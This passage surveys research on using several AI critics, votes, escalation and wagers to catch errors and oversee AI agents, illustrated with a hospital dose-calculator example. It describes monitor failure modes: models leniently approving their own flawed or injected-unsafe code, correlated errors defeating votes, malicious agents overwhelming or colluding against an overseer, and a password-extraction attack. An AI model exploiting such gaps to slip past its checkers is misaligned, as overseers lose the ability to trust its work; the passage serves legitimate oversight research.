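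*RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) shows how wrong the formula can be when the critics are runs of one model. Morandi asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten times which of two answers to a question was correct. A single run was right 74% of the time, so if the runs were independent, all ten would be wrong on about one question in 700,000. The test had only 350 questions, yet all ten runs made the same mistake on some of them. Morandi points out that the runs shared a model and a prompt and differed only through random sampling.

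### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies is the obvious way to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often over 350 models made the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same architecture. Two accurate models also tended to share more of their errors than two inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

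Shared errors also affect how one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. The grading models gave too much credit to weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. A critic that shares the proposer's mistaken belief would let a flaw pass for the same reason.

These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose once both have failed. For critics, how often both fail on the same item matters more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs,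 when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli converted this overlap into an effective number of judges. If N judges have an average error correlation of c, they carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones. Nine judges with c = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. Some of the apparent errors may come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed about.

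The figure of 2.2 measures the judges' value as voters, but critics don't need a majority, since one valid objection can be enough to stop a bad proposal. In the same data, the best single model was right on 718 pairs, while at least one of the nine was right on 949. Some of that gain is due to chance, because there were only three possible answers, and it is useful only if the arbiter can tell which model is right. Still, nine models with heavily correlated errors can give an arbiter a correct answer to choose from much more often than one model can.

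A critic also needs to differ from the proposer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check solutions to problems in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects. They measured how much accuracy rose when only the solutions the checker accepted were counted. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were usually largest when the checker came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model checked itself. The gain also fell as the solver's and checker's answers became more alike.

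Stronger models were no better than weaker ones at improving their own work, and were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models have little left to gain because they already check themselves while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families.

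A search for a mathematical proof shows how a critic from another company can help. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) set AI agents to work on an open problem about sending messages over an unreliable channel. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the agents' twelve claimed solutions, each of which needed approval from all three. Gemini approved three that GPT-5.4 rejected, and described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". No expert has ruled on those three, but Xu and colleagues regard the problem as still open, so they were very probably wrong. With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. The experiment didn't compare adding a different model with running Gemini again, so a second run of Gemini might also have rejected them.

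The same system shows that critics can be missing without anyone noticing. In ten of the twelve reviews, Claude's verdict did not arrive in readable form or a technical error occurred, and the program recorded each failure as a refusal to approve. Because approval had to be unanimous, no proof could have passed in those ten reviews, and the logs looked like a series of unanimous rejections. A hospital that counts silence as approval would have the opposite problem, because it would record a crashed critic as having approved.

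### A second model or a second run

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options directly. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then plant five errors in each. Claude and three models from other companies looked for the 150 errors in 900 review sessions.

In the main comparison, every reviewer worked in a fresh session and saw only the finished item. Two reviews by Claude together found 64 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). Chance would not easily explain a difference this large.

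However, GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song also tried two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one item because a session had failed. They found 76 of the remaining 145 errors, while the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a better reviewer. Using a different model was not enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

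The two reviewers also found more of the same errors than independent reviewers would have. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, for a combined total of 85. Independent reviewers with the same scores would have had about 24 in common and found about 96 between them.

The main comparison used the strongest of Claude's three rounds of reviews, which found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29. Across all the combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. The scoring program may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it compared each finding with a Korean description of the planted error, and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the round that found 56 errors. The program could also credit a reviewer who named the right line but described the wrong problem, and nobody checked its decisions by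 hand.

The best reviewer also varied with the type of work. Claude did better on code, while GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials. This is weak evidence because there were only ten items of each type, but it suggests the hospital should test critics on its own code before choosing.

### Making copies of one model differ

A hospital that can afford only one model can still vary what each copy sees. The simplest method is to start the review in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge the same actions, shown either as something the model had just done or as something a user presented in a new conversation. Models often judged an action more leniently when it appeared to be their own.

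In one coding test, models that rated code in a new conversation scored a randomly chosen working version above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. When they rated code in the same response in which they wrote it, this fell to 89%, mainly because they overrated the failing code. In another test, models had followed unsafe instructions hidden in the code they were editing, and they were up to five times as likely to approve the result if they had just written it. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was also much weaker when a different author's work appeared as the model's own, so a developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of examples may overestimate how well it will check itself.

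Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a smaller benefit. A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original conversation, but its small advantage over a single review there could have been chance. Song's later experiment suggests that this is because changing the conversation does little to change which errors Claude notices. Two fresh Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either one found, while a fresh review and one from the original conversation shared 60%. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%. A new conversation seems to make a critic less lenient but no better at finding the errors it tends to miss.

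A second review can catch errors that the first missed, but it can also add false findings. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 items to compare one fresh review with several forms of a second round. One review found 53% of the planted errors, and adding a second, entirely independent review raised this to 62%. If the two had missed errors independently, the formula would give 78%. Findings that matched no planted error nearly doubled, from 5.2 per item to 9.7, although some of these may have been real flaws that nobody had planted.

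In another version, the reviewer asked questions after the first round and saw the author's answers before the second. The reviewer found 61% of the errors, with 8.5 false findings per item. In pilot tests, it sometimes criticised the answers instead of the work, and telling it not to helped only slightly. Song concludes that one round is best, but this depends on a score that gives equal weight to finding errors and avoiding false findings. A hospital may prefer to use the second round for code that calculates doses but not for screen layout.

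Developers can also keep critics from seeing each other's reports, so that one mistaken remark can't mislead them all. The proof-search system instead stored results from failed proofs and their reviews in a library that later agents could consult. Of the 93 results it added, 24 came from reviews that had rejected a proof. Some were steps in showing that an argument failed, but the library stored them as established facts. The GPT-5.4 run produced no such reviews, but it retrieved results from reviews in the other runs. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this did any harm.

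Withholding the original request from critics is more doubtful. In Song's comparison of models, doing so raised the combined score for two weaker reviewers by two or three points and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Nobody tested whether these gains were due to chance, and one of them shrinks to about a point if failed sessions count as empty reviews. A critic that hasn't seen the request also can't tell whether the proposer left out something the hospital asked for. It may be better to show the request to some critics and hide it from others.

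### Critics that invent flaws

Two early studies from OpenAI showed that model critics are useful but tend to find problems that aren't there. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of texts. Some of them saw eight criticisms from a model, which the researchers generated with different amounts of randomness to make them vary. Readers with this help listed about 50% more flaws. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, helped readers found it 45% of the time and unhelped readers 27%. The writers judged 71% of the helped readers' criticisms to be valid, against 73% of the unhelped readers'. The share of invalid criticisms therefore barely changed, but their number rose because helped readers made more criticisms overall.

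Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could sometimes detect a bad answer but not explain what was wrong with it. Such a critic is of limited use in a dispute, because the arbiter needs an objection that someone can examine.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT, mostly on code where contractors had inserted subtle bugs. It caught substantially more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. But it invented more bugs and complained about more trivial points. A contractor working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

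Adding critics involves much the same trade-off between thoroughness and accuracy that McAleese and colleagues found when selecting critiques of code. They generated 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code, scored them for quality and added a bonus for every passage a critique objected to. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training a model, because finding out would have meant repeating the entire training process for each setting.

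In the 2024 experiment, a contractor removed the false objections. Some newer systems give this job to another model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to read mathematical proofs, list their problems and give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The training rewarded the verifier only for matching experts' scores and using the right format, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct low score and inventing the problems.

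To fix this, they trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings to judge whether the problems in a report really existed and whether they justified the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of its marks for format, accuracy and report quality, so a report that the meta-verifier rated at zero earned nothing. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so errors it shared with the verifier would not show up in the figures.

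Shao and colleagues then used the two checkers in place of human graders. For each new proof, they collected many verifier reports and then several meta-verifier opinions on each report of a problem. A low score stood only if enough reports gave it and most of the opinions on each of those reports confirmed the problem. If no reported problem was confirmed, the proof got full marks. They sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the data. The method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, an assumption that runs through the whole subject.

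Such a filter could save the pharmacist a lot of time. Five independent critics would send her about 17 valid objections and 222 false ones. If a second checker removed 90% of the false objections and 10% of the valid ones, she would see about 15 valid objections and 22 false ones. She could examine those in a little over six hours, but the filter would cause her to miss one or two flaws.

Real filters do discard valid objections. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes a search for software security flaws in which each reported flaw goes through up to three rounds of review. Reviewers in each round see the earlier reviews, and another model then decides based on the evidence in the code rather than simply counting the verdicts. The researchers estimated from their records that using only one or two rounds would have kept 645 reports that the full procedure rejected. Of these, 70 matched real flaws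 and another 28 matched in part. The extra review removed more than five false reports for every one that was at least partly right. That may be acceptable for trivial bugs, but not when any discarded report could be a warning of a tenfold overdose.

### The computing cost

Checking every proof many times quickly adds up to a lot of computation. For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 attempted proofs and checked each one 64 times, or 4,096 checks per problem. They then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the reports from its checks to produce 512 revised proofs. They repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, one round takes about 33,000 checks.

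The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts, rather than the model itself, graded the final proofs. One model wrote and checked all the proofs, which shows that copies can be very useful critics when they are good at the task. If each check has even a 5% chance of detecting a particular flaw, 64 independent checks will miss it only about 4% of the time, but they will still miss any flaw that the model can never detect.

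The cost of critics varies widely with the work. Xu and colleagues spent $5,694 on three runs of their proof-search system, in which only twelve attempts reached the reviewers, though that total includes the agents that wrote the proofs. The 645 additional judgments in *HoF-Bench* cost about $4 in total, or less than a cent each. At that price, the hospital could have five critics read all thousand changes for about $31. The actual cost would be higher, because reading two thousand lines of code costs more than judging one reported flaw. The pharmacist's 37 hours on false alarms would probably still cost far more than the critics.

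## Combining copies by vote

Five independent critics found about 17 of the hospital's 20 flawed changes, but they also objected to 222 sound ones. The pharmacist could cut the false alarms by reviewing only the changes that at least three of the five critics object to. She would then review roughly one sound change a year, but only three of the flawed ones, because each critic finds a given flaw only 30% of the time.

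Voting works better once someone has pointed to the flaw. Suppose three fresh copies review each disputed line, and each judges the objection correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time, and the pharmacist is left with about 16 valid objections and 6 false ones. Voting is the way to settle a disagreement with the least work, since nobody has to argue or investigate further.

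The 97% comes from the formula 3p² − 2p³, where p is each voter's probability of being right. This is the sum of p³, the probability that all three are right, and 3p²(1 − p), the probability that exactly two are. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026), a paper on simulating public reactions to product changes, states that voting improves accuracy only if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently. Copies often err together, which brings the vote's accuracy closer to that of a single voter. The paper also proves that when all the voters are models trained to imitate one teacher, the accuracy of their vote approaches the teacher's as the imitation improves.

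### Christiano's three agents

In October 2016 Christiano turned to voting to fix a weakness in amplification. Suppose ten agents each do part of a task, each has a 1% chance of failing, and one failure spoils the result. The group then fails 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If developers train a model to reproduce the group's behavior, and ten copies of that model divide up a larger task, the failure rate rises to 63%. Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of combining agents into a group that fails less often than any one of them.

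He assumed that each agent is "ε-close to a benign policy". A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation, and a benign policy never sets out to do harm. Roughly, this means that before the agent starts work, an adversary replaces it with probability ε, and otherwise it is benign in every situation. If ε is 1%, one agent in a hundred is bad, whatever question it gets.

His remedy is to draw three agents, let them talk for a while and have each propose an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent may endorse any number of the three proposals. The system picks the proposal with the most endorsements, breaking ties at random.

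If ε is 1%, two or more of the three agents are bad about 0.03% of the time, and the method does not protect against those cases. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. If the group chose at random in those cases, the bad proposal would win a third of the time and the overall failure rate would still be 1%, the same as with one agent. If the two good agents always kept the bad proposal out, the rate would fall to 0.03%. If the bad proposal won one time in ten, the rate would be about 0.32%.

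At the hospital, agents A and B might propose sound versions of the microgram branch while C proposes the faulty one that divides by 100. If A and B endorse each other's versions as well as their own, each sound version has two endorsements and C's has only its own. If A also mistakenly endorses C's version, all three tie at two, and the faulty one has a one-in-three chance of winning. If B makes the same mistake, the faulty version wins with three.

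Christiano needed the good agents to recognise good proposals only somewhat better than chance, because the same voting method can be applied to three groups of three. If a bad proposal wins one time in ten at both levels, using nine agents cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%.

Whether this is enough depends on how fast amplification adds failures. If each agent fails 0.1% of the time, a team of ten fails 1% of the time, and an ideal vote among three such teams reduces that to 0.03%, which is better than a single agent. If each agent fails 1% of the time, a team fails 9.6% of the time and the vote reduces that to 2.6%, which is worse than a single agent. The break-even point is an agent failure rate of about a third of a percent. If a bad proposal wins one time in ten, it takes nine teams of ten to get back to 0.1%. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that some combination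 of the two procedures would raise both capability and reliability.

He also noticed that training a model on rewards between 0 and 1 already provides some of this protection. If the overseer fails at random 1% of the time, the average reward for an action shifts by at most 0.01, so a clearly bad action still scores badly. Voting might still be needed if the model learns imperfectly and keeps some chance of choosing a bad action.

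### Why three identical computers are an easier case

Engineers have long run a calculation on three computers and taken the majority result. This triples the computing required and cuts an error rate of ε to about 3ε². It works because the calculation has one correct result, which every working computer produces.

An agent's task may have many acceptable answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random from 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%. One sound version of the dose calculator might divide by 1,000, another might multiply by 0.001, and a third might store every dose in micrograms. A program comparing their text would find no majority. An approval vote can succeed here, but only if a copy can recognise sound code it wouldn't have written.

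The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A very clever bad agent could do damage even if the other two never accepted its proposal, because its endorsement would decide which of their proposals won. If it saw a fault in A's proposal that A and B had both missed, it would endorse that proposal, which would win by three endorsements to two. A single agent is bad 1% of the time, but a group of three contains a bad one 3% of the time, so voting could make such failures more common. Agents of equal ability can offset this by favouring the better of the two good proposals. Christiano suspected that any scheme would need this balance, and that two humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably not be safe.

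A series of decisions is harder to make by vote than a single one. Suppose the rewrite takes thirty steps and each agent has a different design in mind. Voting on the first step commits the group to one agent's design, and if that agent later fails, the other two may not know how to finish. Christiano answered that the agents must work out a joint plan that any of them could continue. It would also be enough for each pair to agree on a plan, provided the third agent could decide between the two when one of them failed. Planning this way is much harder than picking a winner, and he didn't show how the agents would do it.

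Finally, if the agents have a day and spend half of it criticising one another's proposals, each has only half a day for the problem itself. Christiano wasn't sure anything could make up for the lost time, and he treated a vote as giving up some capability for reliability.

### When most copies are wrong

A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it assumes a small chance of failure on every input. On a question that most copies get wrong, the majority is wrong even more often than one copy is. The effect grows with the number of voters, as the formula shows when it is extended to larger groups that choose between two answers:

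| One copy is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 10% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Christiano's definition excludes this case, because a benign policy must be benign on every input. He treated inputs that make every copy fail as a separate problem. The objection therefore does not undermine his theorem-like claim about rare bad agents, but it matters a great deal for AI models, whose mistakes usually depend on the question.

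A test normally mixes easy and hard questions. If a copy is right 90% of the time on the easy three quarters and 40% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 77.5%. A majority vote of three copies raises that to 82%, but a vote of 101 copies lowers it to 76%, because the majority gets nearly all the hard questions wrong.

You can't tell from a model's average accuracy how much it would gain from voting. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time. One has a 70% chance of being right on every question, so a vote among many copies would almost always be right. The other always gets the same 70% of questions right, so voting doesn't help it. Asking each question twice distinguishes them, because both answers are right on 49% of questions for the first model and 70% for the second. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows how to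 calculate upper and lower limits on a vote's accuracy from a model's average accuracy and the share of questions it gets right both times. The hospital could use these limits to decide whether more copies are worth buying.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the harm from voting on individual questions. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions, with about 64 attempts at each. Taking the most common answer raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for the first model and 66% for the second. The averages still rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses. Agreement among attempts was also a poor guide to correctness. When at least three quarters of the attempts gave the same answer, that answer was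 right 53% of the time for the first model and 29% for the second.

Both models were weak, and the second was barely better than guessing among four options. Voting works better when the voters are usually right. *SafeLawBench* (2025) tested 20 models on questions about safety and law, and voting raised the average score of 18 of them, each of which had scored above 49% before voting. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found gains from voting on easy questions and no change or a loss on hard ones.

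Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they can repeat them just as consistently. Bahuguna cites a test by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Sixty percent of their errors came on questions where their answers stayed at least 80% consistent when the wording changed, so a vote would correct few of those errors.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates how often a group vote is wrong when each worker is wrong 20% of the time. Its error rates correspond to nine workers. If the workers err independently, the majority is wrong 2% of the time. If each worker is wrong 90% of the time on one case in ten, and still wrong 20% of the time on the rest, the majority is wrong 11.8% of the time, and 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. Escalation can miss these unanimous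 errors because it directs attention to disagreement.

A second check can lower the error rate further, even if the checker, such as a pharmacist, can review only 24% of the cases. If the checker is wrong 2% of the time, reviewing the closest votes lowers the error rate to 10.0%, and reviewing random cases lowers it to 9.4%. The best rule starts with the unanimous votes and lowers it to 6.7%. These results are calculated from assumed figures, and with milder shared failures the closest votes are the right ones to check.

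### Regenerating until the checkers approve

Voting also takes many calls when each voter is only slightly better than chance. By a standard bound, reducing the error rate to one in a thousand takes about 1,400 voters who are each right 55% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) estimates that a few dozen calls would be enough for a system that checks each answer and generates a new one whenever a check fails, provided the checker is good at telling right from wrong.

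Watts and Sokol (2026) built a system of this kind in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. A model produces an answer, and several checkers, all runs of one model, vote on it without seeing each other's votes. If too few approve, the system discards the answer and generates another, repeating until one passes.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. Without checkers, the model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6% of the 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, at 6.61 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. In the other experiment, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password from a user who tried to extract it. It leaked the password in 11 of 50 trials without checkers and in 3.2% of 1,000 accepted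 replies with them. The checkers rejected 137 replies, only one of them wrongly. By the paper's cost figures, each accepted reply cost about 10.8 times as much as an unchecked one.

Watts and Sokol say that an answer needed four approvals out of six, but their formula gives their predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% only if three approvals are enough. With four, it gives about 4% and 0.4%. The experiments probably accepted answers with three approvals. If so, requiring four would have done better but cost more.

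In the mathematics experiment, using checkers had an advantage over voting on the answers themselves. Most answers were wrong, so a majority vote would have tended to be wrong too. Although right answers were rarer, the checkers approved 73% of them and 21% of the wrong ones.

The cost of reducing failures further is less certain. Watts and Sokol use the approval rates of individual answers to project that reaching one failure in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the first task and 160 times as much in the second. A simpler estimate, which treats all bad answers as equally convincing, gives 50 and 41 times. Both projections extrapolate far beyond the data, which came from at most 100 answers per task. Watts and Sokol's proof that the failure rate keeps falling also requires the answer most likely to win approval to be safe, which they concede nobody can guarantee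 when the number of possible answers is vast.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows how much depends on that condition in systems where every check must approve. Suppose 20% of proposed rewrites are faulty, and each check passes 10% of faulty ones and rejects 10% of sound ones. If the checks err independently, 2.7% of accepted rewrites are faulty after one check, 0.3% after two and 0.03% after three. With three checks, the system needs an average of 1.7 attempts per accepted rewrite.

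Suppose that one faulty rewrite in ten has its error in a branch that no checker reads, so it always passes. The share of faulty rewrites among those accepted is 5.0% with one check, 3.3% with two and 6.7% with ten. Each extra check rejects more of the sound rewrites, while those with the unread error still pass.

The results are good on work that a strong model can check well. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, where each problem needed the answer to the one before. When the model did a whole chain in one call, it got every step right in 64 chains. When it worked step by step and a checker had to accept each step, it got all 70 chains right, using about two and a half times as much input text. Without the checker, it got 65 right, although those runs also reread the whole history at each step. In a separate arithmetic test, the model's error rate varied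 sharply between steps, so a single average would again have hidden the cases where repetition helps least.

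## Settling disputes by spending more on the disputed point

A vote takes about the same effort whether a question is easy or hard, and the copies spend no longer on a line that divides them than on one where they all agree. Escalation reserves extra effort for disputed claims, which may get longer runs, more copies, another round of argument or some of the pharmacist's own time. Someone then has to decide which disagreements are worth that effort. In *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), Christiano proposed that the two sides could show this by betting.

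### Betting on the verdict

Alice and Bob disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty. Both want to convince Judy, who has less time and knows less about the subject. She asks each of them to bet on what she will conclude if she hears the whole argument. Because the bet is about her own verdict, she can always settle it, even if nobody learns who is right about the minimum wage.

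Suppose Alice gives herself a 90% chance of convincing Judy, and Bob gives himself 10%. Their odds agree, so they have nothing to bet on, and Judy can adopt the 90% estimate without hearing their arguments.

Suppose each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Someone who expects to win 60% of the time breaks even by risking 60 to win 40, because 0.6 × 40 equals 0.4 × 60. Judy makes this bet with both sides and hears the argument. The loser pays her 60, she pays the winner 40, and she keeps 20. If a hearing costs her 30, the stakes must be 1.5 times as large, so that each side risks 90 to win 60 and she keeps 30. She earns the same whoever wins, so the money gives her no reason to favour either side.

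The more the two sides' odds conflict, the smaller the stakes they need. If each side claims a 90% chance of being right, they can pay for the same hearing by each risking 33.75 to win 3.75. If each claims 51%, each would have to risk 765 to win 735, and they would probably find a cheaper way to settle such a small difference.

Very small bets reveal little about what the bettor believes. Christiano pointed out that Alice, whatever she believed, might risk ten cents to win one cent in order to impress Judy. Judy therefore keeps raising the stakes until the odds nearly agree or the difference between them covers the cost of a hearing.

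A reader objected that the final odds would depend on which side was richer and could risk more. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one side will risk as much as Judy's time is worth. Otherwise, she has to put up some of her own time. Another reader doubted that he would offer even 80 to 1 on something he was 99% sure of, because anyone willing to take the bet might know something he didn't. This caution should help the scheme, since it brings the odds closer together before anyone asks for a hearing.

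### From a continent to one hill

Betting on the whole question saves Judy time only when Alice and Bob agree on the odds. Christiano expected larger savings from bets on parts of an argument. If Alice summarises a study, Bob can offer a summary that he thinks represents it better, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. If they agree on the odds, Judy uses those odds as evidence in the main argument. If not, the bets pay for a hearing on that summary alone, where they can bet on still smaller claims.

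Judy can use everything she has learned by then, but she has to read each claim as she would have read it at the start. Christiano's example is the claim that an algorithm is "efficient". Bob can't win by explaining later that experts give the word a technical meaning, unless Judy would have understood it that way at the start.

His main example is a dispute about the number of trees in North America. Suppose both sides know the true number, but Bob gives a false one. Judy asks for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. Bob's three figures must add up to his false total, so at least one of them is false too. If the American figure is false, Judy might next ask how many trees stand on each side of the Mississippi. The two sides keep dividing the area until they disagree about a single hill, where Judy can have someone count. The three countries cover about 22 million square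 kilometres, so 31 halvings are enough to reach a plot of about one hectare. Bob can foresee this, so he shouldn't be willing to bet much on the false total.

The check on prime numbers described earlier similarly halved the range again and again, but it chose each half at random and found the error only one time in 8,000. In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, an opponent chooses the half. With a range of 8,000 numbers, about 13 halvings would then lead to the error every time, as long as the opponent knows that 1 is not prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check one number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that a judge needs to read only about 23 bits to check a calculation of a million simple logical steps, if an opponent points to the faulty step.

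Honest experts would find the trees harder. They have different information, and they would probably combine several estimation methods instead of dividing up a map. Judy can use any estimate they agree on. When they disagree about an estimate, each side expects to win only with some probability, and the betting works as before.

### Paying in minutes of attention

If Alice and Bob argue about many claims, they can bet with attention points instead of money. One point might be worth a minute of Judy's time, and at the start she hands out only enough points to cover the total time she is willing to spend. Anyone who runs out of points can't make more claims or take up more of her time.

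This makes luck a problem. Christiano's rule of thumb is that with N similar claims, no stake should exceed 1/√N of the total pool. The square root appears because wins and losses partly cancel out, so the typical net result of N even bets is about √N times the stake. Suppose Bob has 300 points and makes 100 bets, each of which he is equally likely to win or lose. If we apply the rule to his own budget, his stakes should be at most 30. Leaving out the arbiter's fee, his chance of losing everything before the end is:

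| Stake per bet | Share of Bob's budget | Chance that he runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 62% |
| 30 | 10% | 32% |
| 15 | 5% | 5% |

A critic who has run out of points can't object to the next faulty dose calculator. Even at Christiano's limit, about a third of critics would run out through bad luck, so a designer should probably stay well below it.

The same points can back many claims because most of them return to the winners. A hundred stakes of 30 points total 3,000, ten times Bob's budget. Christiano thought the ratio of total stakes to budget could grow exponentially if each claim rested on further arguments with their own bets.

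He left several details open, including how Judy should estimate the length of a hearing before it starts. She could guess, or Alice and Bob could bet on the length too. The estimate probably shouldn't include smaller disputes that arise during the hearing, because she gets paid for those separately.

### Can anyone predict the arbiter?

Wagers are useful only if the two sides can predict the verdict reasonably well. Part 2 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial in which forecasters predicted what a researcher would conclude about historical claims from a book, and she then studied a random sample of the claims. According to Part 1, each unit of resources spent on forecasters with ties to the organisers' network reduced uncertainty 72% as much as a unit spent on the researcher herself. Crowdworkers' predictions were worse than her own initial guesses.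 At the hospital, critics who have never seen the pharmacist's verdicts might bet just as badly.

A later proposal, *AI safety via market making*, has one AI model predict what a judge will end up believing while another presents arguments meant to shift the prediction. Once no argument shifts it, the prediction estimates what the judge would believe after hearing all the arguments.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with no separate judge. One copy of a model estimated the probability that a claim was true, and another copy argued against the estimate for up to ten rounds. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model became 11 to 18 percentage points more accurate on all five tests, but two open-weight models from OpenAI became less accurate on four of the five. Gho and colleagues assumed both copies acted in good faith.

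### Ten agents, one or two of them helpful

In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, a post on the website Arbital, Christiano applied wagers to agents that nobody trusts. He imagined ten programs, each about as capable as a person. At least one or two probably want to help, the others may be malicious, and the overseer doesn't know which are which. A vote would be useless here because the malicious agents might hold a large majority. Christiano's proposal, which he called very rough, works as follows:

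1. Each agent receives a budget of points and runs slowly in its own separate environment. It can spend points on more computing power.
2. Any agent can propose an action and claim that the overseer would approve of it. It also estimates what she would pay for the time it spent thinking.
3. Any other agent can challenge the action or the price. The two then argue before the overseer, with wagers to limit how much she has to hear.
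4. If no challenge succeeds, the system carries out the action and pays the proposer. If one succeeds, the system drops the action, and the proposer has to compensate the challenger.

Suppose eight of the ten agents would let the faulty dose calculator through. One of the other two can stop it by finding the line with the error and showing the pharmacist the arithmetic. The eight could try to exhaust the pharmacist with false objections, but their points limit how many they can raise. If each has 60 points and loses at least 10 in every failed ten-minute dispute, they can force at most 48 hearings, or eight hours of her time, before they have to earn more.

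Christiano guessed that the scheme would work if and only if the arguments worked. In that case, malicious agents who interfered would lose points to the helpful ones. This requires at least one helpful agent who can recognise a harmful proposal, still has points to spend and can convince the overseer. Even with ten independent agents, each with a 15% chance of being helpful, there is a 20% chance that none is. Ten runs of one model would be worse, because they are likely to be all helpful or all malicious.

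The agents can also propose changes to the rules. An honest agent who notices a loophole can recommend closing it immediately, provided it has enough points to win the argument. Malicious agents can propose rule changes too, and honest agents would need enough points to defeat those proposals. Christiano also considered having the agents argue about which of them wanted to help, so that the overseer could remove the rest. He warned that this might be especially hard to settle, since perhaps none of them is reliably helpful in every situation. He thought collusion would be a significant concern for agents that care only about collecting points.

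### Arguing or working it out together

When Alice's and Bob's odds conflict, Judy keeps the difference, so both lose less if they narrow their disagreement before they reach her. They could do more research, ask an expert, or give up a few points for Judy's opinion on one key issue. Christiano called this "talking it out".

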